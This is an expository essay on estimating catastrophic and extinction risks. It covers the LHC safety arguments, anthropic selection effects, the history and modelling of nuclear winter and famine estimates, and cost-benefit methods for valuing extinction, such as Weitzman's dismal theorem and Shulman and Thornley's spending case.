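According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ for a black hole disaster at the LHC. Even Kent's strictest standard would allow a risk that small. But such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only if its reasoning is correct.

Ord and colleagues set this out in a short formula. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the statement that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways that exclude each other. The probability of each is the chance of being in that situation multiplied by the chance of catastrophe there, and the total is their sum:

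$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

A safety report supplies only $P(X \mid A)$. Suppose it is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Then

$$P(X) = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. More precise physics would barely change it, since the answer would still be one in a million if the report had given $10^{-40}$ instead of one in a billion. The correction matters only for very small probabilities, because adding one in a million to a risk of 10% makes no practical difference.

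The chance that the report has a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The supernova argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error. High stakes don't prevent mistakes. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, American designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

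The formula doesn't give a value for $P(X \mid \neg A)$, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. In the example above, raising it to one in ten would lift the total to 1 in 10,000, while lowering it to one in a billion would leave the report's original figure intact. Retraction rates can't be used to estimate this probability, because a wrong argument may still have a true conclusion. An arithmetic slip might change a limit by a factor of two, whereas an error in basic physics might remove it. Anyone who uses the formula must therefore judge how dangerous the experiment seemed without the safety argument, which was largely what people disagreed about.

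Ord and colleagues thought this was a reason for more work before the LHC started. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought a figure that low needed a separate argument and couldn't just be assumed.

A critic might reply that the case against colliders would also forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this is safe either. Its proponents answered that no known mechanism connects dropping a pencil with the end of the world, so not dropping one seems just as likely to cause it, and the two risks cancel out. This answer works for pencils, but it makes the case against colliders depend on how plausible the proposed mechanism is, which is again a question for physicists.

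The best practical remedy is to use several arguments that don't share assumptions. Three independent arguments that each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing would all fail only once in a million cases. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for building their analysis in layers, although the layers are not fully independent because they all rely on some of the same physics. Ord and colleagues also recommended that other groups repeat the calculations and that a "red team" be appointed to argue that the experiment is dangerous. The 2008 group was weak in this respect because four of its five members worked at CERN. CERN did have a committee of outside scientists review and endorse the report, and in 2011 it added that the first LHC data from heavy nuclei had confirmed the main assumptions about strangelets.

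### What survivors cannot observe

Both colliders have run for years without a disaster, but if one had happened, nobody would be left to record it. This problem, called an observation selection effect, affects any estimate based on the Earth's past, because only histories that leave observers can be observed.

Suppose that half of 1,000 Earth-like planets suffer a giant impact, and that scientists later evolve on all the planets that were spared but only a tenth of those that were hit. Of the 550 planets with scientists, only 50, or about 9%, have evidence of an impact, although the true rate was 50%. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that people systematically underestimate the frequency of asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby stellar explosions for this reason. The effect should be weaker for asteroids than for the others, because astronomers can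 also count asteroids in the sky and craters on the Moon.

Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that there is no such bias. Suppose a disaster that always prevents observers from evolving strikes either 1% of planets or 50%, and we don't know which. The chance that a planet escapes and has observers is 99% in the first case and 50% in the second, so our clean record favours the safer hypothesis by about two to one, exactly as it would without any selection effect. But if we take our own existence for granted, a clean record was certain in both cases and is not evidence for either. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether our existence counts as evidence, which philosophers have not settled.

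Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, tried to avoid the problem by using the date when the Earth formed. If catastrophes often sterilised parts of the universe, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, before their region was hit. The Earth formed fairly late, so such catastrophes must be rare, at most about one per billion years. Earlier work had put the risk from accelerators at less than a thousandth of the natural risk, which gave an upper limit on the accelerator risk of 1 in a trillion a year.

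*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* argued that this reasoning contains a "fundamental error". The method works only if a catastrophe would also stop planets from forming in the same place later. Vacuum decay would do that, but a strangelet that destroys one planet would not affect planets that have yet to form. The Earth's age is therefore weak evidence about the probability of most of the proposed disasters.

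In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used a different record, the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would be about 10%. They concluded that the annual natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, or about 1 in 870 per century. From the longer history of the genus *Homo*, they derived a likely limit ten times lower.

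They also concluded that selection effects were unlikely to change these limits much. The limits are consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals and, unlike crater counts, cover natural dangers that nobody has discovered yet. But they apply only to dangers that people have faced throughout the past two hundred thousand years, so they are almost no help in estimating the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens.

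## Nuclear war: a global danger studied mostly in parts

American analysts began studying the danger of nuclear war in the 1940s and produced detailed estimates of what a bomb would do to a building, a missile silo or an army. But for nearly forty years they paid little attention to what a large war would do to countries that no bomb had hit.

### Counting targets and surviving missiles

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation founded in 1948, led much of the early work, according to the US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). Analysts calculated how many weapons each side would have left after a surprise attack. Suppose an attacker fires two warheads at each of 1,000 missile silos, and each warhead has a 70% chance of destroying its target. Each silo has a 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, chance of surviving both, so the victim keeps about 90 missiles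 to retaliate with. In 1958 Thomas Schelling argued that if both sides' weapons could survive an attack, neither would have a reason to strike first.

The United States used such calculations for decades to choose weapons and assess treaties. Because the calculations produce a number of missiles, they leave out smoke, harvests and neutral countries, and better data on any of these would not have changed the result.

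Studies of bomb damage also served military planning. The National Academies found that the public studies funded by the Defense Department between the late 1950s and late 1970s were mostly meant to improve estimates of damage to enemy targets and American forces. They cite Lynn Eden's finding that the military concentrated on blast and systematically understated fire. Cold War planners also modeled injuries from broken glass poorly because they thought them militarily unimportant, even though windows at Hiroshima and Nagasaki broke over an area nearly 16 times larger than the area of serious structural damage.

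Fallout received more attention, partly because it spreads far beyond the target. But the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* (1975) reported that relatively few studies had examined worldwide, long-term effects. The agency had asked the National Academy of Sciences to study them. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, summarised the academy's finding that a large war might damage the environment irreversibly and that quite small changes could greatly reduce food production, but that scientists understood the processes too poorly to estimate how likely or severe this would be. The office also concluded that the effects nobody could calculate were at least as important as those people had tried to calculate.

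### How burning cities could cause a famine

In 1982 two atmospheric chemists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks, pointed out that smoke from a nuclear war might block the Sun. They considered wildfires burning for two months and estimated 200 to 400 million tonnes of airborne particles over half of the northern hemisphere. At midday in summer, this would reduce sunlight at the ground by a factor of between 2 and 150. Later researchers added burning cities and worked out the rest of the sequence, which the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) traces from the first explosion to the food supply:

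1. Heat from the explosion ignites materials kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires in the rubble. If there is enough fuel, the fires can merge into a firestorm, with a strong column of rising air.
2. The fires release soot, which absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. The warm air rises and carries the soot higher. Scientists have observed this above large wildfires.
3. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, soot can remain for years and spread around the world.
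4. Less sunlight reaches the ground. The land cools quickly, the oceans cool slowly, and rainfall changes. The smoke also damages the ozone layer, which lets in more ultraviolet light.
5. Crops fail in the cold, including in countries that took no part in the war.

The best-known early study is *Nuclear Winter*, published in *Science* in December 1983 and usually called TTAPS, after the initials of Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan. Its main scenario was a war with a total explosive yield of 5,000 megatons, equivalent to 5 billion tonnes of TNT. In this scenario, fires produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke, roughly half from cities and suburbs and a third from wildfires. Temperatures in the interior of the northern continents fell by up to about 35°C, to around −23°C.

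The researchers measured how much light the smoke would block by its optical depth, $\tau$. The share of direct sunlight that gets through is

$$\frac{I}{I_0} = e^{-\tau}$$

About 61% of direct sunlight gets through at an optical depth of 0.5, 5% at 3, and under 1% at 5, although some scattered light also reaches the ground. In TTAPS, optical depths ranged from about 0.5 to 20 and persisted for three to four weeks. The climatic effect does not grow in proportion to the smoke, partly because doubling the smoke makes little difference once it blocks nearly all the light.

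### From nuclear winter to nuclear autumn

The astronomer and television celebrity Carl Sagan described the findings in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, about two months before *Science* published them. He also argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level that could trigger a nuclear winter. Critics accused him of using unsettled science to campaign for disarmament, and the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel complained in *Nature* in 1986 that research on nuclear winter lacked scientific integrity. These complaints gave other scientists a reason to distrust the subject but did not show that the predicted temperatures were wrong.

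The modelling also had weaknesses. TTAPS treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and included the warming influence of the oceans only as a rough correction. In 1985 the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, examined a war of 6,500 megatons. Its central estimate was 180 million tonnes of smoke, but its scenarios ranged from 20 to 650 million. According to the National Academies, the study estimated cooling of 10°C to 20°C within 10 to 25 days.

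In *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986), Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model with winds and an ocean. They found milder and shorter cooling than earlier studies had, and compared it to autumn. They thought the worst global outcomes extremely unlikely, but the phrase "nuclear autumn" made their results sound more reassuring than they were. They still considered the effects harmful, because even a brief cold spell in the growing season can ruin a harvest.

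Sagan's reputation on the subject suffered again in 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt the climate of southern Asia. The smoke stayed too low to do so. The scattered oil fires were a poor test of nuclear winter because they did not form one huge firestorm, but they did show that a large amount of smoke is not enough by itself to disrupt the climate. By then the Cold War was ending, and serious research on the consequences of nuclear war nearly stopped.

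### Famine estimates and the dispute over soot

Research on the subject revived in 2007, when Toon and colleagues considered a war in which two countries each dropped fifty Hiroshima-sized bombs on the other's cities. The total yield was 1.5 megatons, about one three-thousandth of the main TTAPS scenario. They estimated that the fires could produce up to about 5 million tonnes of soot, depending on the countries. In a companion study, Robock and colleagues found that 5 million tonnes of soot cooled the world in their climate model by an average of 1.25°C and reduced rainfall by about 10%, with effects that lasted roughly a decade.

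In *Global food insecurity and famine from nuclear war soot* (*Nature Food*, 2022), Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They ran a climate model with six amounts of soot in the stratosphere, from 5 to 150 million tonnes. They then used the results in models of crops and fisheries to calculate how many people each country could feed once its stored food ran out. The table gives three of the six cases.

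| War | Soot, million tonnes | Deaths from the attacks | Deaths from hunger by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In each case, hunger kills at least nine times as many people as the attacks, so a study that covered only blast and fire would miss about 90% of the deaths or more. The two larger wars would pass the 25% threshold that Kemp and colleagues proposed for a global catastrophe, but none of the three would cause extinction.

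The totals depend on the severe assumptions that countries stop trading food and that each gives some of its people just enough to live on and the rest nothing. Continued trade or emergency foods could save many lives. But the estimates leave out fuel and fertiliser shortages and ultraviolet damage to crops, which could make the famine worse.

Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, dispute how much soot the fires would send high into the atmosphere. They simulated the fires in a war like the one Toon's group had described and found that only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes of soot would rise above 12 km, less than a twentieth of the 5 million tonnes in the earlier climate study. This smaller amount had no statistically significant effect on temperature or rainfall. When they put the full 5 million tonnes into the stratosphere, they also found cooling,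 of up to 2°C, so the two groups disagree much more about fires than about climate.

The Los Alamos group based its fuel estimates on an American suburb. A dense city might contain far more to burn, and a hotter fire would lift its smoke higher. This is a strong reason not to treat the group's result as typical, but it does not show that the higher figure is right, because nobody has good maps of the fuel in modern cities. Scientists are divided on how nuclear war would affect the climate (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*).

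### Two official reviews, each with part of the problem left out

The 2023 review began with a proposal by Martin Hellman, a long-standing advocate of nuclear risk analysis. According to Johns Hopkins APL, a defence research laboratory, he wanted prestigious scientific bodies to estimate how often nuclear deterrence would fail. Congress ordered a study of the methods, but the committee's task did not include making an estimate.

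The committee started from Kaplan and Garrick's three questions and added a fourth, about the period in which the events might happen. It doubted the value of a single overall probability because there is little direct evidence and governments change their behaviour in response to one another. The paths to war also overlap, so analysts can't estimate each one separately and add up the results. Experts even disagree about whether more weapons or better missile defences would raise or lower the risk. James Scouras found in *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* that published judgements of the likelihood ranged from zero to certainty.

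The committee concluded that an overall figure "may have little or no policy relevance". During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, President Kennedy put the risk of war at between one third and one half, but he could not decide what to do from that figure alone. His blockade raised the immediate risk, while leaving the Soviet missiles in Cuba might have created a greater one later, so he needed to compare the options. The National Academies likewise suggest that relative risks may be more useful to decision makers than absolute ones.

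That is good advice for choosing between nuclear policies, but it is less useful to a government deciding how much to spend on preventing nuclear war and how much on preventing pandemics. To make that decision, the government needs at least a rough idea of the absolute risk of each.

The 2025 review covered the environmental effects. The committee described four scenarios for future modelling, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but did no modelling itself and did not connect the scenarios to outcomes. It found that scientists can simulate the climate fairly reliably, but understand fires, ecosystems and how societies would respond much less well. It recommended that several research groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do.

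The committee stressed that uncertainty accumulates at each step from explosion to famine. Suppose there are five steps, and the estimate for each could be wrong by a factor of three. If all five are wrong by that much in the same direction, the final figure is wrong by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the combined error is typically closer to a factor of 12. Better climate models can't correct an error in the estimated amount of soot.

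Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported that the committee wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. Many older studies did assume far larger arsenals than countries now have. But existential risk research also needs to cover the unlikely extremes, because an average war could be survivable even if the worst one was not.

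Even these reviews each covered only part of the subject. The 2023 committee left climate effects to the later study, which excluded the direct effects of radioactive fallout, and neither estimated the overall risk.

### The United Nations panel

A new UN panel has a wider remit, which includes climate, radiation, health, farming and the world economy, over periods from days to decades, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The General Assembly created the panel in December 2024, although Britain, France and Russia voted against it. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* dates the last comparable UN study to 1988.

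The panel has 21 members, including a scientist from Los Alamos, and first met in September 2025. It held a public consultation in New York in April 2026 and scheduled a session in Geneva for September 2026. Its final report is due in 2027. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, an invited contribution from existentialcrunch, drew on work by a group that plans how to feed people after global disasters. This is a small link between nuclear research and existential risk studies, two fields that Jehn and colleagues had found cite largely separate literatures.

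The panel will have to avoid prejudging its findings. The Nation's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025) quotes Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the Nagasaki bomb, as hoping to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". Existing research does not support a claim that strong, since many people survive even the largest war in Xia and colleagues' study.

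Other researchers have included nuclear war in an ordinary health ranking. Benton (2026), in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, reports that a commission of *The Lancet* compared 17 threats by the years of healthy life that people might lose to them by 2100. The commission counted famine as part of the harm from nuclear war and ranked such a war near the top.

### Secrecy, politics or lack of method?

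Secrecy has made the research harder because outside scientists can't see war plans and have to guess which places would burn. The 2025 review had a classified first phase, and the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) is a shortened public version of a restricted report. But Crutzen and Birks, TTAPS and their critics all published openly, so secrecy hardly explains why, for decades, almost nobody studied the smoke.

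Lack of method is a better explanation for the years before 1982, when the government's own advisers said they could not calculate the global effects of nuclear war. Even then, the method was lacking partly because of what the military had asked for. Planners kept concentrating on blast, although Hiroshima had shown in 1945 that a nuclear bomb could burn a city.

After 1983, politics, broadly defined, explains more of the gaps in research. Researchers had a plausible mechanism, rough estimates and a clear disagreement to resolve, and computers were improving quickly. Most of the work stopped anyway when the Cold War ended and governments lost interest. As late as 2023, the National Academies knew of no extensive study of nuclear winter by the US government. More funding could improve maps of urban fuel and models of fires, but it would not produce a record of past nuclear wars from which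 to calculate the likelihood of one.

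## Cost-benefit analysis: putting a value on extinction

Even if a government knew the exact probability of nuclear war, it would need to put a value on the loss to decide how much to spend on prevention. Governments usually get such values from cost-benefit analysis, in which economists express a policy's gains and costs in money and recommend the policy if the gains are larger. The method works well for road barriers and clean-air rules, but economists derive its monetary values from losses far smaller than extinction.

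### The price of a small risk

Agencies that write safety rules put a price on preventing a death, which economists call the value of a statistical life. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, describes two ways to estimate it. Researchers ask people what they would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, often about 1 in 10,000, or observe how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their risk this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. That makes the value of a statistical life $11.8 million, the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021. The department's range was about $7 million to $16.5 million.

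The $11.8 million figure makes little sense for large risks, since hardly anyone could pay that much to escape certain death. Multiplying it by the 8 billion people now alive would put the cost of extinction at about $94,000 trillion, more than 800 times the world's annual economic output.

A small cut in the risk of extinction is easier to price, because it changes each person's risk of death only slightly. If a programme lowered this year's chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive, on average. At $11.8 million per life, that is worth about $94 billion, or $11.80 per person. The $11.8 million figure reflects American incomes, and at $1 million per life the same programme would be worth $8 billion. If the US government counted only its own 330 million residents, the programme would save 330 lives, worth $3.9 billion at the American figure.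 A programme that cost $5 billion would pass if the government counted everyone but fail if it counted only Americans. All of these figures exclude people not yet born.

### Distant losses and absent people

Economists also discount future losses, which means that they count a loss for less the later it comes. A loss $L$ that occurs in $t$ years has a present value of

$$PV = \frac{L}{(1+r)^t}$$

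where $r$ is the discount rate. At 3% a year, a loss 200 years away counts about 1/369 as much as the same loss today, so 8 billion deaths would weigh about as much as 22 million deaths now. At 7%, they would weigh about as much as 11,000.

People discount partly because money invested today grows, and partly because they are impatient. Economists often build the rate from impatience, $\delta$, and economic growth, $g$, using the formula $r = \delta + \eta g$. Here $\eta$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If $\delta$ is 1%, $\eta$ is 2 and growth is 2%, the rate is 5%. Most of that rate rests on the assumption that future people will be richer, which a global catastrophe could make false. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, discussed a version that also allows for uncertain growth:

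$$r = \delta + \eta g - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 s^2$$

The last term depends on $s$, the standard deviation of growth. If $s$ is 2 percentage points, it lowers the rate by only 0.08 points, but an $s$ of 20 points lowers the rate by 8 points, to −3%, so future losses count for more than present ones. The old dispute over how impatient a society should be may therefore matter less than the value of $s$, which economists can only estimate from limited data.

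People not yet born can't answer surveys or take dangerous jobs, so they have no willingness to pay. They enter the calculation only if people now alive would pay on their behalf. Shulman and Thornley want governments to count this altruistic willingness to pay. As a precedent, they cite the US Department of Justice, which once considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If each American would give $5 a year to help humanity recover from a future catastrophe, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges for survivors. However, any such figure is likely to be unstable. In the experiments by Schubert and colleagues, a short reminder of the long term roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad.

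### The dismal theorem

Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, asked what happens to cost-benefit analysis when nobody can learn from experience how bad the worst outcomes might be. His answer, which he called the dismal theorem, uses climate change as its example but applies to any danger without a clear upper limit on the damage. The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose that welfare depends on consumption, $C$, through a power function, $U(C) = C^{1-\eta}/(1-\eta)$. An extra unit of consumption is then worth $C^{-\eta}$. If $\eta$ is 2, the unit is worth 4 times as much to people who have lost half their consumption and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99% of it.
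2. Let $y$ be the growth of consumption over about two centuries, measured as the logarithm of $C$. Economists know the average of $y$ but not its spread, $s$.
3. If they did know $s$, and $y$ followed a normal curve, terrible outcomes would be rare enough for the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption to be finite.
4. In fact they have to estimate $s$ from a limited number of observations, $n$. A run of mild results suggests a small spread, but it is also compatible with a large one. Averaging over all possible values of $s$ turns the normal curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has a fat tail. For very large losses, the probability density falls only in proportion to $|y|^{-(n+k)}$, where $k$ stands for the strength of prior knowledge.
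5. Since $C = e^y$, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is proportional to

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\eta y} f(y)\,dy$$

As losses get larger, $e^{-\eta y}$ grows exponentially while the density $f(y)$ shrinks only as a power. Their product eventually grows without bound, so the integral is infinite. More data can move the point where the exponential growth dominates to larger losses, but the integral remains infinite.

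Taken literally, the result implies that people today should give up almost everything to send a little guaranteed consumption to the future. Weitzman didn't recommend that. He capped the loss by setting a minimum level of consumption below which people die, and linked this level to a number, $\lambda$, that works like the value of a statistical life. He put $\lambda$ for one person at very roughly 100 times consumption per head, and presumed it would be much higher for civilisation as a whole.

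The cap makes the answer finite but heavily dependent on $\lambda$. In Weitzman's example, society faces a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, and $\eta$ is 2. Society should then be willing to pay about 83% of its consumption to remove the danger if $\lambda$ is 1,000, but 33% if $\lambda$ is 100. Nobody has data that could show which value is right for a civilisation.

Weitzman thought the problem was much less serious for asteroids than for climate change. Astronomers have many observations of orbits and past collisions, so $n$, the number of observations, is large and the probability of a big impact is well established. He had no comparable record of how the climate responds to such a fast release of greenhouse gases.

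### What the critics left standing

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are too special to support such a broad conclusion, because many uncertain situations don't meet them. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he used the example of an asteroid to criticize the power function. Suppose the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. The function implies that it should pay even if the chance of an impact were 1 in $10^{1,000,000}$, but real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when the cost of removing them is enormous.

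Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would be no reason to prefer one policy to another, however much damage they would do.

His third objection was empirical. In a simplified version of the theorem, the infinity appears only if $\eta$ is at least one more than an exponent describing how quickly large losses become rare. Nordhaus examined economic declines in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, along with a second set of consumption disasters, and mostly found exponents between about 2.3 and 4.5. With an exponent of 3, $\eta$ would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. But this evidence has the same weakness as most disaster data. The most extreme losses in the main sample all came from Liberia, which could still get trade and aid from other countries. That would not be possible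 after a global collapse.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that his point didn't depend on the mathematics he had chosen. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, tested how much the results depended on that choice. He agreed that an extra unit of consumption becomes very valuable when people are close to starvation, but saw no reason for its value to become infinite. He compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of warming, both with about a 10% chance of 4.5°C or more, and assumed that the value of extra consumption stops rising at some temperature. The table shows the results of his formulas for $\eta = 2$, with the value of extra consumption set to 1 at zero warming.

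| Value of extra consumption stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

With the limit at 6°C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending than the fat-tailed one, because it makes moderately high warming more likely and the limit prevents the extremes from dominating. Pindyck concluded that whether a tail is fat or thin doesn't settle how much to spend. However, with the limit at 15°C, the fat-tailed distribution justifies more spending, so his numbers also support Weitzman's complaint that the result depends on where economists put the limit.

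Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed the dispute. Some critics had argued that an infinite value for the first unit sent to the future doesn't mean people should send everything, because each further unit is worth less. Millner accepted the mathematics but noted that it assumes a sacrifice today yields a guaranteed gain later, which no climate policy can provide. Others had argued that physics limits how far the planet can warm by any given date. Millner replied that consumption could still fall to zero at some finite temperature. If $\eta$ is 1 or more, any chance of zero consumption makes expected welfare infinitely negative.

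He did accept the objection to the power function, since other reasonable functions give finite answers even with a fat tail. But someone then has to choose a function, which means deciding how bad a catastrophe is for a whole society. Millner showed that adding up individual preferences may not help. Even if no individual considers any outcome infinitely bad, the sum can still be infinite, because the most risk-averse people can dominate it.

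Millner also found that the usual welfare functions handle deaths badly because they track average welfare. A disaster that killed half of humanity and left the survivors as well off as before would not count as a loss. He preferred critical-level utilitarianism, which values each life by how far its welfare exceeds a fixed level. This method counts the lost lives, but it gives catastrophes less weight than the dismal theorem does.

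The theorem's infinite result therefore doesn't hold, but its practical warning still applies. Economists who leave out the worst outcomes need to show that including them would not change their conclusion, and for extinction they usually can't. Even Nordhaus, who thought nobody had found a real case where the theorem applied, concluded that such events deserve careful attention.

### Why catastrophes cannot be assessed one at a time

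Cost-benefit analysis can give a finite answer that is still impossible to act on. Pindyck imagined 12 possible catastrophes. Society would pay 10% of its income to avoid any one of them if it were the only threat, but avoiding all 12 would take 120% of its income.

In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) worked out how to choose which catastrophes to avert. The usual rule is to approve every project whose benefit exceeds its cost. This works for a dam, which barely changes a country's income. But preventing a global catastrophe may cost so much that people have noticeably less to spend on everything else, and each further dollar they give up then reduces their well-being more.

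In one of their examples, two catastrophes will certainly occur at a known future date unless society prevents them, and each will halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at that date. With $\eta = 2$, society would be willing to pay 40% to prevent one of them, so each project passes the usual test. But it would pay only 60% to prevent both. Martin and Pindyck compared total welfare, where a number closer to zero is better:

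| Choice | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Prevent neither | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | −4.73 |

The best choice is to prevent exactly one. Their rule for the second project compares its cost with the extra amount society would pay, as a share of what it would have left after paying its maximum for the first. If $w_1$ is the willingness to pay for preventing one catastrophe, $w_{1,2}$ for preventing both, and $\tau_2$ the cost of the second project, society should go ahead only if

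$$\frac{w_{1,2} - w_1}{1 - w_1} > \tau_2$$

Here the left side is (0.60 − 0.40) / 0.60, or 0.33, which is less than 0.35.

Other dangers can also make prevention more attractive. If there were only one catastrophe in this example, society would pay 33% to prevent it. The threat of a second raises that to 40%, because people expect to be poorer and so value what they have left more. Martin and Pindyck also give a case with three catastrophes in which preventing the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost, yet the best policy is to prevent only the other two. A government that started with the worst danger and worked down the list would therefore choose the wrong policy.

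The result is a strong objection to studying climate change, pandemics or nuclear war in isolation, as most economists have done. It applies less directly to extinction, because in Martin and Pindyck's main model a catastrophe destroys only part of consumption and can happen again, so there are always survivors. The conflict between projects also disappears if prevention is cheap, as several writers have claimed it is for extinction.

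### Using the method anyway

The judge Richard Posner made an early attempt to price extinction in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). He valued the loss of the human race at $600 trillion, or roughly $100,000 for each person then alive, far below the official American value of a life. For the particle collider at Brookhaven, he assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year, which gave an expected loss of $60 million a year that he could compare with guesses at the value of the research. He also worked backwards from spending to the probability it implied. If a government spends $6 million a year to remove a danger that would cost $600 trillion, it is acting as if the danger had a chance of about 1 in 100 million a year. This method can show when a budget makes sense only if the danger is almost impossible, though it can't show what the right budget is.

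Jason Matheny went further in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) by counting future generations without discounting them. He considered a $20 billion programme that would halve the chance of extinction by asteroid this century, from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million. If humanity would otherwise survive for another 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, the programme would save an average of 8 billion years of life, at $2.50 per year.

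Almost all of that value comes from people who don't exist yet. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the same programme saves 4,000 lives at $5 million each, which is still below the American value of a statistical life. If only Americans count, it saves 165 lives at about $120 million each and clearly fails the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley criticise Matheny for counting future generations and then comparing the result with spending limits that governments designed for the present generation. A government that approved every project on this basis would spend far more than most voters would accept.

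Their own case avoids future generations and uses the standard American method. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. From published estimates, mainly Ord's, they put the chance of one from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI at 17% or more over the next century, and about 1.85% over the next decade. They then assess a package of measures for the United States, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety:

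1. The package costs less than $400 billion over ten years and lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that is about 181,500 lives.
3. At the Department of Transportation's lowest value, $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
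4. If all the benefit comes at the end of the decade, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost. About $517 billion of it goes to Americans already alive.

Several of these assumptions are cautious. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a cut of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits exceed the costs more than twentyfold. The value of a statistical life also fits this case fairly well, because each American's risk falls by about 1 in 1,800, which is larger than the changes economists usually study but not vastly larger.

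The weakest step is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction, which is a judgement. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points, or a thirtieth of the risk they estimate for the decade. That seems achievable if the estimate is right. If the true risk were 0.05%, even eliminating it would not justify the cost.

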